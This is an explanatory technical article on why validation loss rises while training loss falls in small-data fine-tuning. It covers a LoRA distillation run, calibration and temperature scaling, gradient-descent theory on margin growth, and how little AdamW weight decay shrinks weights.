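# Diverging training and validation loss in small-data fine-tuning: what it shows when dropout and weight decay do not stop it

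## What do training and validation loss show when a model is fine-tuned on little data?

Fine-tuning means further training a pretrained model, one that has already learned from a very large body of text or images, on examples of a particular task. Often only a few hundred or a few thousand examples exist. With so few, the model's error on the training examples tends to fall towards zero, while its error on examples kept aside falls for a while and then rises. Many practitioners read the start of that rise as the start of overfitting, which means fitting particulars of the training sample at the expense of performance on new cases. Google writes more cautiously in its developer documentation that such curves "suggest" overfitting. How well the curves support that interpretation depends on what they measure.

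### Loss and data sets

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The cross-entropy loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token. For example, if the correct token after "The capital of France is" is "Paris" and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. One confident mistake at 0.01 adds as much loss as about 44 predictions at 0.9. For a classifier the formula is the same, with the correct label in place of the correct token.

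When the examples are prompts with model answers, developers usually count only the tokens of the answer. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, for instance, leave the prompt out of the loss and add up the losses on the answer's tokens, each predicted from the prompt and the part of the answer before it. Dividing that sum by the number of tokens, $n$, gives the average that loss curves normally plot:

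$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (-\ln q_i),$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the model gave to token number $i$ of the answer.

Before training, the developer splits the examples into a training set and a validation set. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers), computes its updates from the training set only. The developer uses the validation set to compare settings and decide when to stop training. Those decisions let some information about the validation set leak into the final model, so the deep-learning textbook published by Manning advises keeping a completely separate test set for the last evaluation.

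Training loss is the average cross-entropy on the training set, and validation loss is the same average on the validation set. The generalisation gap is validation loss minus training loss, with both measured in the same way. Divergence is the phase in which training loss keeps falling while validation loss rises from its minimum.

### Methods of fine-tuning and regularisation

At each training step, the optimiser computes the loss on a small batch of examples and changes the weights slightly to lower it. An epoch is one full pass over the training examples.

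Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* writes the adapted version of a weight matrix W as W + γBA, where B and A are thin matrices and γ is a constant. The rank r, the dimension that B and A share, determines how many weights LoRA trains. For a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 12.8 million weights, whereas LoRA at rank 8 trains 8 × (3,584 + 3,584), or 57,344. LoRA often improves the model nearly as much as full fine-tuning does. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned nine models on four customer datasets, using 5,000 examples from each. LoRA recovered a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in validation loss while training 3.1 to 12.6% as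 many parameters.

Standard ways to limit overfitting include dropout, weight decay and early stopping. Dropout sets a randomly chosen share p of the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes) to zero during training, but is off during evaluation. Weight decay shrinks the trained weights by a small fraction at each step, and its coefficient λ controls how much. Early stopping keeps the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the best validation score instead of the last one. The developer usually sets a "patience", the number of evaluations without improvement after which training ends; the example code in Hugging Face's *Understanding Learning Curves* uses three.

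### A run on a few hundred competition problems

Baral, Khanal and colleagues (2026) published an unusually clear pair of training and validation loss curves in *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models*. They trained a small "student" model, Qwen2.5-7B, on worked solutions written by a much larger "teacher", DeepSeek-R1. The solutions were to problems from the John O'Bryan Mathematics Competition at Northern Kentucky University, which supplied 671 problems from 2011 to 2025. The teacher attempted 651 and got 594 right, and only those 594 verified solutions served as training material. The data were split by year, with 2011–2021 for training, 2022–2023 for validation and 2024–2025 for testing. The student trained with LoRA at rank 8, in batches of four, for 1,000 steps. Regularisation was light, with a LoRA dropout of 0.05 and no reported weight decay.

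The conditions differ from those of pretraining in ways that affect the loss curves. The student already answered 64.67% of the problems correctly before any fine-tuning. The run was also short, but it repeated the same solutions several times. One pass over 594 solutions at four per batch takes 149 steps, so 1,000 steps amount to at least 6.7 epochs. If the verified solutions are spread evenly over the fifteen years, about 436 of them fall in the training years, and the run lasted about nine epochs.

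Fine-tuning trains 11.534 million parameters, which is only 0.151% of the model but more than 19,000 parameters for each solution. It is fairer to compare bits than counts. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained LoRA adapters on random token sequences, where only memorization can lower the loss, and found that the adapters held 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. At that rate, 11.534 million parameters could hold 23 to 39 million bits.

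Schulman argues in the Thinking Machines Lab article that the total loss over a first epoch gives an upper bound on the bits needed to memorise a dataset. Even if every one of the 594 solutions filled the 2,048-token limit, that bound would be about 1.6 million bits at the student's starting loss of 0.928 nats (1.34 bits) per token. An adapter's capacity depends on where it is placed, and Tan and colleagues measured only 0.53 bits per parameter when they confined an adapter to the attention layers of a smaller Qwen model. Even at that rate, the student's adapter could hold the whole training set more than three times over. However, their adapters trained for at least 16,000 steps, so capacity alone does not show how much of it a run of 1,000 steps will use.

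The gap and the last column in the table below are calculated from the published losses. The last column converts validation loss into a probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct held-out tokens.

| Iteration | Training loss | Validation loss | Gap | Typical probability of the correct held-out token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.928 | – | 40% |
| 200 | 0.210 | 0.374 | 0.164 | 69% |
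| 400 | 0.054 | 0.555 | 0.501 | 57% |
| 600 | 0.014 | 0.616 | 0.602 | 54% |
| 800 | 0.013 | 0.787 | 0.774 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.826 | 0.822 | 44% |

Over the first 200 iterations, the model got much better at predicting solutions to problems outside the training set. Between iterations 200 and 400, training loss fell by another three-quarters and validation loss rose by half. By the end, the model gave the correct token a typical probability of 99.6% on its training text and 44% on the held-out text. Baral and colleagues think the adapter shifted from learning reasoning patterns that carry over to new problems to learning the exact wording of the training solutions. The curves are consistent with that interpretation, but loss curves alone cannot show what a model has stored.

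Validation loss was lowest at iteration 200, so Baral and colleagues trained five new models for 200 iterations each, using different random seeds. These models averaged 69.43% on the competition problems, with a standard deviation of 0.17 points, compared with 64.67% for the student model before fine-tuning and 67.59% for the model from iteration 1,000. Early stopping improved the score, but the score covers all 651 problems, including those from the training years, so it mixes recall with performance on new problems. The small spread between seeds also doesn't account for chance in which problems the competition set. The standard error for a score near 68% on 651 problems is about 1.8 points, roughly the size of the difference between the two fine-tuned versions, although comparing them problem by problem would be more precise.

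The student's score on MATH-500, a set of problems that did not appear in training, rose from 70.1% to 73.1% after 200 iterations, which is cleaner evidence of a gain on new cases. On the competition's own test years, the loss was 1.258 for the 200-iteration models and 1.837 for the 1,000-iteration model, so it was higher after longer training, as the validation loss was. The test loss of 1.258 is oddly high, at more than three times the validation loss at the same point, so either the later years were much harder to predict or the two losses were calculated differently. Only the comparison between models on the same set is meaningful here.

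One more thing in these numbers deserves notice. Validation loss more than doubled after iteration 200, and accuracy dropped by less than two points.

### Common shapes of the two curves

Sometimes training loss keeps falling while validation loss levels off. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025), a report on a language model for the energy sector, gives an example from a much larger dataset, where about 15,000 held-out examples made up 2% of the total. In the LoRA run, validation loss declined and then flattened. In the full fine-tuning run, it reached a plateau and then began to rise while training loss kept falling. The best checkpoint from full fine-tuning had a validation loss of 0.72, slightly lower than LoRA's final value, so it predicted held-out text better even though LoRA's validation curve had the better shape.

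A gap between training and validation loss is not a fault in itself. Any model that learns something specific from its training examples will predict them better than others, and the gap widens whenever training loss falls faster than validation loss, even if both are improving. In the John O'Bryan run, the best checkpoint had a gap of 0.164. Before training, the model had fitted neither set, and its validation loss of 0.928 was the worst in the table. Even at iteration 1,000, when the gap was 0.822, the model predicted held-out solutions somewhat better than it had at the start, with a validation loss of 0.826. Developers want good predictions on new cases, and validation loss estimates this directly, at least for the probabilities the model assigns. They can compare its level with that of the untuned model and other runs, and its direction shows whether further training is still helping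 by that measure. Subtracting the training loss adds information about memorisation rather than about prediction on new cases.

The U-shaped validation curve of the John O'Bryan run is common when a model trains on the same data repeatedly. O'Neill and colleagues found that validation loss began to rise after about two epochs on their customer datasets. Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned models on 200 to 51,200 worked solutions and tracked how often the model's top prediction matched the next token of the training text. For Olmo3-7B, this share was 75.7% after one epoch, 92.2% after eight and 100% after 32. It depended mainly on the number of epochs and hardly on the number of examples. Validation loss kept rising as the share approached 100%, although task performance improved in their experiments.

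Validation loss can fall only briefly before it starts to rise. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents about invented events, mixed into ordinary web text at a rate of 5%. Even at that rate, the models quickly overfitted the repeated documents. When the invented documents made up half or all of each batch, the models appeared only to memorise them verbatim, without generalising first.

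The number of epochs before validation loss starts to rise should depend on the amount of data and the size of the model. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to 21,345 pretraining runs in which the best number of epochs grows as the 0.39 power of the amount of unique data and shrinks as the 0.55 power of model size. By this formula, validation loss would start to rise about 2.5 times sooner with a tenth of the data, and about 3.5 times sooner with a model ten times larger. These exponents can't be relied on for fine-tuning, because the models were trained from random weights and were diffusion models, which fill in masked text instead of predicting the next token. O'Neill and colleagues found that extra examples lowered the validation loss but left the best number of epochs at about two.

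A third shape, a sudden drop in loss at the boundary between epochs, appears only in the training curve. Howard and Whitaker (2023) drew wide attention to it in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, after fine-tuning a model on multiple-choice science questions. Training loss dropped from 0.8 to 0.5 at the end of the first epoch and from 0.5 to below 0.2 at the end of the second, with little change in between. They first suspected a bug, but other developers then reported the same stepwise pattern with different training code, and with both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

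The epoch boundary shows in the training curve because software computes the loss on each batch just before the model learns from it. In the first epoch, every example is new, barring duplicates, so the training curve is in effect a curve for unseen data. After that, the model has already trained on every example. The size of the drop when the second epoch begins reflects how much the model retained from a single exposure.

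Howard and Whitaker tested this by training for two epochs with the examples in the same order, raising and then lowering the learning rate (the size of the optimiser's steps) within each epoch. In the second epoch, training loss fell sharply on the batches seen at a high learning rate in the first, and rose again on those seen at a low one. Validation loss worsened while training loss was falling. Memorisation after one exposure accounts for all of this, and later work supports the idea that it happens, at least for some text. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter model for a single epoch on a million short sequences from each of six sources. Afterwards, the model could reproduce word for word between 0.015% (web text) and 4.6% (emails) of the sequences from each source, excluding those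 it could already reproduce. Duplicated and templated text probably accounts for much of the email figure. For some of the memorised sequences, a single optimiser step sharply reduced a high loss.

Liu and Ma (2024), in *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon*, studied a similar-looking pattern with a different cause, in which training loss drops at the start of each epoch and then climbs gradually until the next. They reproduced the sawtooth in small language models trained from scratch and traced it to the combination of the Adam optimiser and the reshuffling of examples between epochs, which lets some examples come up twice in quick succession. The pattern nearly vanished when they stopped reshuffling, and they concluded that it does not necessarily indicate overfitting. In either case, the training curve alone does not show how the model performs on new examples, so it has to be read alongside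 the validation curve.

When validation loss starts to rise, the usual advice is to regularise. Hugging Face recommends dropout and weight decay, and Howard and Whitaker suggested that much more dropout might help with models that memorise so fast. The John O'Bryan run used little dropout and apparently no weight decay, so weak regularisation might seem to explain its U-shaped validation curve. But when developers set both well above the usual defaults, training loss often still approaches zero and validation loss still rises after its minimum.

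## Why can validation loss rise while accuracy holds?

Validation loss can rise without a matching fall in accuracy. In the John O'Bryan run, validation loss more than doubled while accuracy fell only slightly. Accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first, whereas cross-entropy depends on the probability the model gives the correct answer and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If a model keeps making the same mistakes with increasing confidence, its validation loss rises while its accuracy stays the same.

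### A worked example

Take a classifier that chooses between two classes. For each example it computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The difference between the two logits is the margin m, and the class with the higher logit gets a probability of 1/(1 + e^−m). Suppose the model gets 90 of 100 validation examples right and has the same margin on every example, whether it is right or wrong. Its loss is ln(1 + e^−m) on each right answer and ln(1 + e^m) on each wrong one, so its validation loss is

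$$L(m) = 0.9\,\ln(1+e^{-m}) + 0.1\,\ln(1+e^{m}) = \ln(1+e^{-m}) + 0.1\,m.$$

As the margin grows, the logarithm on the right-hand side approaches zero, while 0.1m, the error rate times the margin, grows without limit. The table also includes a training loss, which assumes that the model gets every training example right with the same margin.

| Margin m | Probability of the chosen class | Training loss | Validation loss | Share of validation loss from the ten mistakes | Validation accuracy |
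|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 0.413 | 32% | 90% |
| 2.2 | 90.0% | 0.105 | 0.325 | 71% | 90% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.507 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 1.000 | over 99.9% | 90% |

The two losses diverge as they do in small-data fine-tuning. Training loss falls almost to zero, while validation loss reaches a minimum and then triples, even though the model makes the same ten mistakes throughout. Validation loss is lowest at a margin of m = ln 9, or about 2.2, where the model's confidence matches its accuracy of 90%. The model is underconfident at smaller margins and overconfident at larger ones.

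Only the scale of the logits is wrong here, so dividing them all by one constant corrects the problem. Dividing by 4.55 reduces a margin of 10 back to 2.2 and returns the loss to 0.325. For a margin of 5, the constant is 2.28. Accuracy stays at 90% because dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is larger. This procedure is called temperature scaling, and the constant is the temperature. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on held-out examples. The validation loss after this division is the temperature-scaled loss, which can be used to test whether a rise in validation loss is more than overconfidence.

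### Why confidence keeps growing

Once a model classifies every training example correctly, its training loss is still above zero, and the optimiser can lower it further by widening the margins. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analysed this process in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* for a linear model, which multiplies the features x of an example by a weight vector w and predicts the class from the sign of the result. The training data are linearly separable, meaning some weight vector classifies every training example correctly. Making such a vector longer always lowers the loss, so no finite weights reach the minimum of zero.

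Soudry and colleagues proved that after t steps of plain gradient descent the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t),$$

where ŵ is the maximum-margin vector, the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t, and for almost all datasets it stays bounded. The weights therefore grow without limit, and their direction approaches that of ŵ.

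The margin grows logarithmically because the loss flattens as the margin widens. At a large margin u, the slope of the loss has a magnitude of roughly e^−u, so each step widens the margin by an amount proportional to e^−u. After t steps, the margin is therefore about log t. The loss is also roughly e^−u, so the training loss falls as 1/t.

The same growth raises the loss on validation examples that the model gets wrong. If ŵ misclassifies even one validation example, the loss on that example grows in proportion to log t, and Soudry and colleagues proved that the validation loss then grows at least that fast. For instance, if the example's margin under ŵ is −1, every tenfold increase in training steps adds about 2.3 nats to its loss. Few models get every validation example right, so in this setting validation loss normally rises if training continues long enough.

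Accuracy can improve while validation loss rises. For almost all datasets, the distance between the weights and the maximum-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log t, so the boundary between the classes can keep moving long after the training loss has become tiny. Soudry and colleagues illustrated this with an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
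|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Validation loss more than doubled while the error rate fell by over a quarter, though not steadily. If the misclassified images accounted for all of the loss, the average loss per misclassified image would have risen from 4.2 to 13.3 nats. Soudry and colleagues advise using validation error rather than loss to decide when to stop training. Validation error is harder to rely on when the validation set is small, because an accuracy of 90% on 100 examples has a standard error of three percentage points.

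Guo, Pleiss and colleagues described the same pattern in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They trained a 110-layer image classifier on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 250 and 375. Test loss and test error both dropped at the first cut. Test loss then rose as the network overfitted, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. They interpreted this as a trade-off in which the network's accuracy improved but its probabilities got worse.

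Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and plotted the test loss separately for images it classified correctly and incorrectly. After epoch 150, the loss on correctly classified images kept falling, so the whole increase in test loss came from misclassified images, on which the network grew more confident in the wrong class. The researchers attributed this to growing weights, and their comparison with focal loss supports that explanation. Focal loss reduces the contribution of examples the network already predicts confidently, and the networks trained with it ended up with smaller last-layer weights and a test loss that stayed low.

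Fine-tuning meets few of the theorem's conditions. The theorem covers a linear model trained by plain gradient descent with a small fixed step size and no regularisation. Soudry and colleagues extended it to deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer of weights after the pattern of active units has stopped changing. Developers usually fine-tune many layers at once with Adam or a variant. In a small experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam also reached zero training error but settled on a different direction from the maximum-margin one. Weight decay also changes the result because it stops the weights from growing forever.

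Fine-tuning does often meet the condition of fitting the training data perfectly, as Olmo3-7B did in the experiments of Kopiczko and colleagues. But the theorem's speeds may not apply. In the John O'Bryan run, training loss fell about fiftyfold between iterations 200 and 1,000, whereas a 1/t law would give a fivefold drop. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict when validation loss will start rising in a fine-tuning run, or how steeply. It does show that whenever a model can fit its training set and trains on cross-entropy, the optimiser keeps raising confidence, because correct answers alone don't bring the loss to zero.

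### Calibration error and refinement error

In the worked example, a loss of 0.325 remained at the best temperature, and anything above that came from stating the wrong confidence. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, build on a general version of this split. Let f be the probabilities that a model gives for an example, and let C be the actual frequencies of the classes among all examples that get those same probabilities. If the model is 99% sure of its answer on a large group of examples and right on 90% of them, then f is 99% and C is 90%. The expected loss on new examples is the sum of two parts:

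$$\text{expected loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,f)]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[H(C)]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the extra loss from predicting f when the true frequencies are C. H is entropy, the loss that remains when the predicted probabilities are correct. Calibration error is the loss due to over- or underconfidence, and refinement error measures how poorly the model's outputs separate the classes. At a margin of 10, the loss of 1.000 in the example is 0.675 calibration error, from overconfidence, and 0.325 refinement error. At a margin of 1, calibration error is 0.088, from underconfidence.

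Berta and colleagues proved that refinement error is the lowest loss achievable by applying a function to the model's outputs. Searching through all functions would badly overfit a finite validation set, so they fit only a temperature and use the temperature-scaled loss as their estimate of refinement error. Subtracting this estimate from the ordinary validation loss gives an estimate of calibration error.

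Calibration error and refinement error need not reach their minima at the same time. When the model classifies the whole training set correctly, 100% is the right level of confidence there, so the optimiser keeps pushing confidence towards it. That level is too high for new examples, because the model still gets some of them wrong. Calibration error on the validation set starts to grow once confidence exceeds accuracy there, but the model may still be learning to tell the classes apart. If so, validation loss is lowest at a point where calibration is already getting worse and refinement is still improving.

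Berta and colleagues make this precise for a linear classifier and two classes with normally distributed features. Its error rate and refinement error depend only on the direction of the weight vector, which they summarize with a number called the expertise level. Calibration also depends on the vector's length, suitably measured, and is perfect when that length equals the expertise level. Training does not force the two to be equal. In this setting, temperature scaling removes the calibration error entirely, because dividing the logits by a constant has the same effect as dividing the weight vector's length by that constant.

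They also found the opposite order in logistic regression. When they varied the strength of regularisation, refinement error could reach its minimum before calibration error did, especially if a few informative features were mixed with many useless ones. A model can then get worse at separating the classes while its calibration is still improving, so training past the lowest validation loss does not always improve its rankings.

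Berta and colleagues tested how much the distinction matters in practice by training two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and WideResNet, ten times each on three datasets. They chose one checkpoint by its validation loss and another by its temperature-scaled loss, then applied temperature scaling to both. The losses and accuracies below are test-set averages.

| Dataset and model | Loss, chosen by validation loss | Loss, chosen by temperature-scaled loss | Accuracy, chosen by validation loss | Accuracy, chosen by temperature-scaled loss |
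|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.798 | 0.771 | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.123 | 0.120 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers), ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.119 | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers), WideResNet | 0.109 | 0.109 | 97.3% | 97.3% |

The gains are modest. The method lowered the loss by about 3% on CIFAR-100, raised accuracy by half a point or less on CIFAR-10, and made almost no difference on SVHN. Berta and colleagues also tested it on tables of numerical and categorical data. On the larger datasets, the ordinary loss reached its minimum earliest on average, the temperature-scaled loss reached its minimum later, and accuracy peaked late. But stopping on the temperature-scaled loss showed an advantage only from about 10,000 examples, with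 1,600 of them used for validation. With a few hundred examples in total, the estimate of this loss may be too noisy to pick a better checkpoint.

Temperature scaling can reveal a large calibration error in a model fine-tuned on little data. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared several calibration methods for Llama-2-7B after LoRA fine-tuning. On ARC-C, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, temperature scaling cut the loss from 1.64 to 0.90, while accuracy stayed at 64.9%. On WinoGrande-S, where each question has two possible answers, the loss fell from 2.75 to 0.68. Assigning 50% to each answer gives a loss of 0.69, so before scaling, the model's probabilities were much worse than an even guess, even though it answered 68% of the questions correctly.

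The ARC-C comparison is safer to rely on than the WinoGrande-S result, which has some puzzling details. Accuracy on WinoGrande-S was one point lower with temperature scaling, which can't change the top answer, so the two accuracy figures probably come from different runs. Lin and colleagues also report choosing each checkpoint by its validation loss, and it is hard to see how that would select a model with a loss of 2.75 on a two-answer task.

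A single temperature does not always remove most of the calibration error. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the larger Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics problems, temperature scaling lowered the loss on the worked solutions only from 2.165 to 1.96. A Laplace approximation, which averages predictions over a range of plausible weights, lowered it to 0.81. The share of correct final answers was 49.8% both with the approximation and with no calibration. Much of the loss therefore came from something other than wrong answers, but the overconfidence was too uneven for a single temperature to correct. A high loss after temperature scaling therefore does not prove that the model has become worse at ranking answers.

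### Right and wrong options in language models

In multiple-choice tests, a language model assigns probability to every possible text, not only to the listed options. The evaluator typically computes the model's loss on each option and marks the answer correct if the right option has the lowest loss. Accuracy therefore depends only on the differences between these losses, while validation loss measures their absolute level.

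Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, tracked the loss on right and wrong options in a one-billion-parameter autoregressive model, which predicts text one token at a time. They trained it from random weights for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion unique tokens. At the first checkpoint, after 3,600 steps, the loss was already clearly lower on the right options. As the model overfitted, the loss rose on both, but it rose faster on the wrong options, so the gap kept widening. Benchmark scores also kept improving.

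Suppose the loss on the right option rises from 20 to 24 nats, and the loss on a wrong option from 22 to 32. Both options have lost probability to texts that are not on the list, so the model has become worse on this question by the absolute measure. But the gap between the options has grown from 2 to 8 nats, which makes the model much better by the relative measure. If probability is normalized over these two options alone, the loss on the right one falls from ln(1 + e^−2), or 0.127, to ln(1 + e^−8), or 0.0003.

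In a language model, the loss can rise even on questions that the model answers correctly, and even as the right answer's lead over the wrong ones grows. This can't happen in the worked example with two classes. The two probabilities add up to one, so any probability the right class loses goes to the wrong class, and the gap moves against the right answer. A rising average loss with stable accuracy in the two-class case therefore means growing confidence in a fixed set of mistakes.

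Ni and colleagues suggest that repeated training makes the model overconfident about certain stretches of text, which raises the loss wherever new text differs from them. They extend the idea to written answers, where overconfidence about tokens that don't affect the result might do little harm to task performance. This is a hypothesis, though the results from their code models are consistent with it. They trained an autoregressive model with 1.7 billion parameters for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens of code. Its validation loss began rising early, but its benchmark results typically declined only later.

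The experiment was on pretraining, whereas a fine-tuned model starts with much more knowledge and trains on far less text. The widening gap is also an average, so it could come from questions the model already answered correctly, in which case accuracy would not change. The benchmark scores are the evidence that the model improved, and the gap explains how it could improve while validation loss rose.

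### When the loss of calibration matters

Less accurate probabilities harm anyone who relies on them, even if the model's top answer stays the same. Lin and colleagues give the examples of a system that declines to answer when its confidence is low and one that passes uncertain questions to a larger model or a checker. When a model is overconfident, its wrong answers are less likely to trigger these safeguards. At a margin of 10 in the worked example, the classifier is 99.995% sure of each of its ten wrong answers. Probabilities also matter when software samples a language model's output at random, since they determine how often each token appears. Software that always picks the most probable token is less affected, and some heavily overfitted models even produce better text that way, an effect known as hyperfitting.

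Temperature scaling can repair part of this damage, but it may work less well when the data change. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on OBQA, a set of elementary science questions, and measured expected calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. With temperature scaling, the error was 7.2 percentage points on OBQA's test questions and between 16 and 23 points on questions about computer science, engineering, law and health. Without scaling, the error on those four subjects was between 34 and 38 points.

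Improving a model's calibration can lower its accuracy. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) reports that the validation loss of fine-tuned language models became very large on several datasets. Weight decay kept the loss down and improved calibration, but usually lowered accuracy. A developer who compares such runs by validation loss alone may choose the less accurate model.

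Loss can also rise on particular examples for reasons other than overconfidence. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results from fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that people have labelled by how the two sentences relate. With LoRA, the loss on pairs with contested labels rose during training. Full fine-tuning produced the most confident predictions, with an average top probability of 0.96, compared with 0.80 for LoRA at rank 16 and 0.76 at rank 4. If growing confidence were the cause, full fine-tuning should have shown the strongest rise in loss, but it showed the weakest. The confidence figures come from a single random seed, and a comparison between methods can't exclude some role for confidence within the LoRA runs. Still, the result shows that developers should measure overconfidence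 before blaming it for a rising loss.

The model's rankings may also get worse, which is more serious. Ni and colleagues found this too when they trained autoregressive models for 96 epochs on one billion unique tokens. The models with eight billion parameters overfitted more than those with one billion and did worse on the benchmarks.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied when fitting the training set perfectly does this kind of harm. Like Soudry and colleagues, they analysed a linear model trained by gradient descent, but they assumed noisy labels and more parameters than training examples. They proved a limit on how far loss and error can differ in one direction:

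$$\text{excess error} \le \sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{\text{excess loss}},$$

where "excess" means the amount above the best achievable value. If the loss is within 0.02 of the best possible, for example, the error rate is at most 20 percentage points above the best possible. A low loss therefore guarantees a reasonably low error rate. A high loss guarantees nothing about the error rate, which may be excellent or poor.

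With noisy labels, a model that fits every training label can easily have poor accuracy, because fitting the wrong labels moves the boundary between the classes. Rescaling the logits cannot move it back. Wu and colleagues simulated a problem with 2,000 features and 1,000 training examples. Loss and classification error on new data were both small when they stopped training at the right time, and both grew as the model approached fitting every training label. They proved that without early stopping, the loss on new data grows without limit and the calibration error never disappears. For a broad class of such problems, any model that fits all the training labels also requires exponentially many examples to get close to the best error rate, while a model stopped at the right time requires only polynomially many.

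## Why does weight decay often change so little in fine-tuning?

Weight decay can limit growing confidence because logits grow partly as a result of growing weights, and weight decay shrinks the weights at every step. Its effect depends on how much it shrinks them before training ends. In full fine-tuning on a small dataset, it often shrinks them by well under 1%.

### How far AdamW shrinks the weights

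Developers usually fine-tune language models with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser with weight decay built in. At step t, it updates each weight w as follows:

$$w_t = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,w_{t-1} - \eta_t u_t, \qquad u_t = \frac{\hat g_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here η is the learning rate, ĝ is a running average of the gradient (the slope of the training loss with respect to that weight), v̂ is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The term ηu lowers the training loss. Because Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, u is usually no larger than about 1, whatever the scale of the loss. The factor (1 − ηλ) applies the weight decay.

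Over a run of T steps, decay alone multiplies the starting weights by

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\eta_t\lambda) \approx \exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\Big).$$

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) use this kind of product in *Straight to Zero* to work out how much a model's initial weights contribute to its final ones, and they approximate the product from the average learning rate. Lowering the learning rate steadily to zero halves that average, so it roughly halves any small shrinkage.

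In plain gradient descent, adding a squared-weight penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², to the loss is equivalent to weight decay, because the penalty's gradient is λw and each step subtracts ηλw. But Adam divides this term, along with the rest of the gradient, by the gradient's typical size. Weights with large gradients then shrink less than weights with small ones, and λ no longer sets the fraction by which weights shrink. AdamW avoids this by keeping the decay out of u.

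Suppose a developer trains on 1,000 examples for eight epochs in batches of 16, which takes 500 steps. The table shows how much decay alone would shrink the weights at a constant learning rate.

| Method | Learning rate | Sum of learning rates | Shrinkage at λ = 0.01 | Shrinkage at λ = 0.1 | Shrinkage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00002 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
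| LoRA | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

In full fine-tuning, even λ = 1, ten times the usual pretraining coefficient, would shrink each weight by only 1% over the run. For a weight of 0.02 and λ = 0.1, the decay part of an AdamW step moves the weight only 0.2% as far as a full-sized Adam step. Over all 500 steps, decay moves the weight about as far as one full-sized Adam step.

The LoRA figures apply to each of the two factors, B and A. At a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1, their product would shrink by 63% if both factors started at full size. But B starts at zero and grows during the run, so updates made late in the run have little time to decay. If B's weights grew by equal steps throughout, they would end up about 21% smaller than without decay.

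The same λ = 0.1 can shrink the weights by 0.1% or 5%, depending on the learning rate. A report of a fine-tuning run should therefore give the product of λ and the summed learning rates, which is λ × learning rate × steps when the learning rate is constant. It should also say which version of AdamW the developer used. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) points out that the major software libraries multiply λ by the learning rate, whereas the original AdamW paper set the strength of the decay separately. At a learning rate of 0.00002, copying a coefficient from one convention to the other changes the decay by a factor of 50,000.

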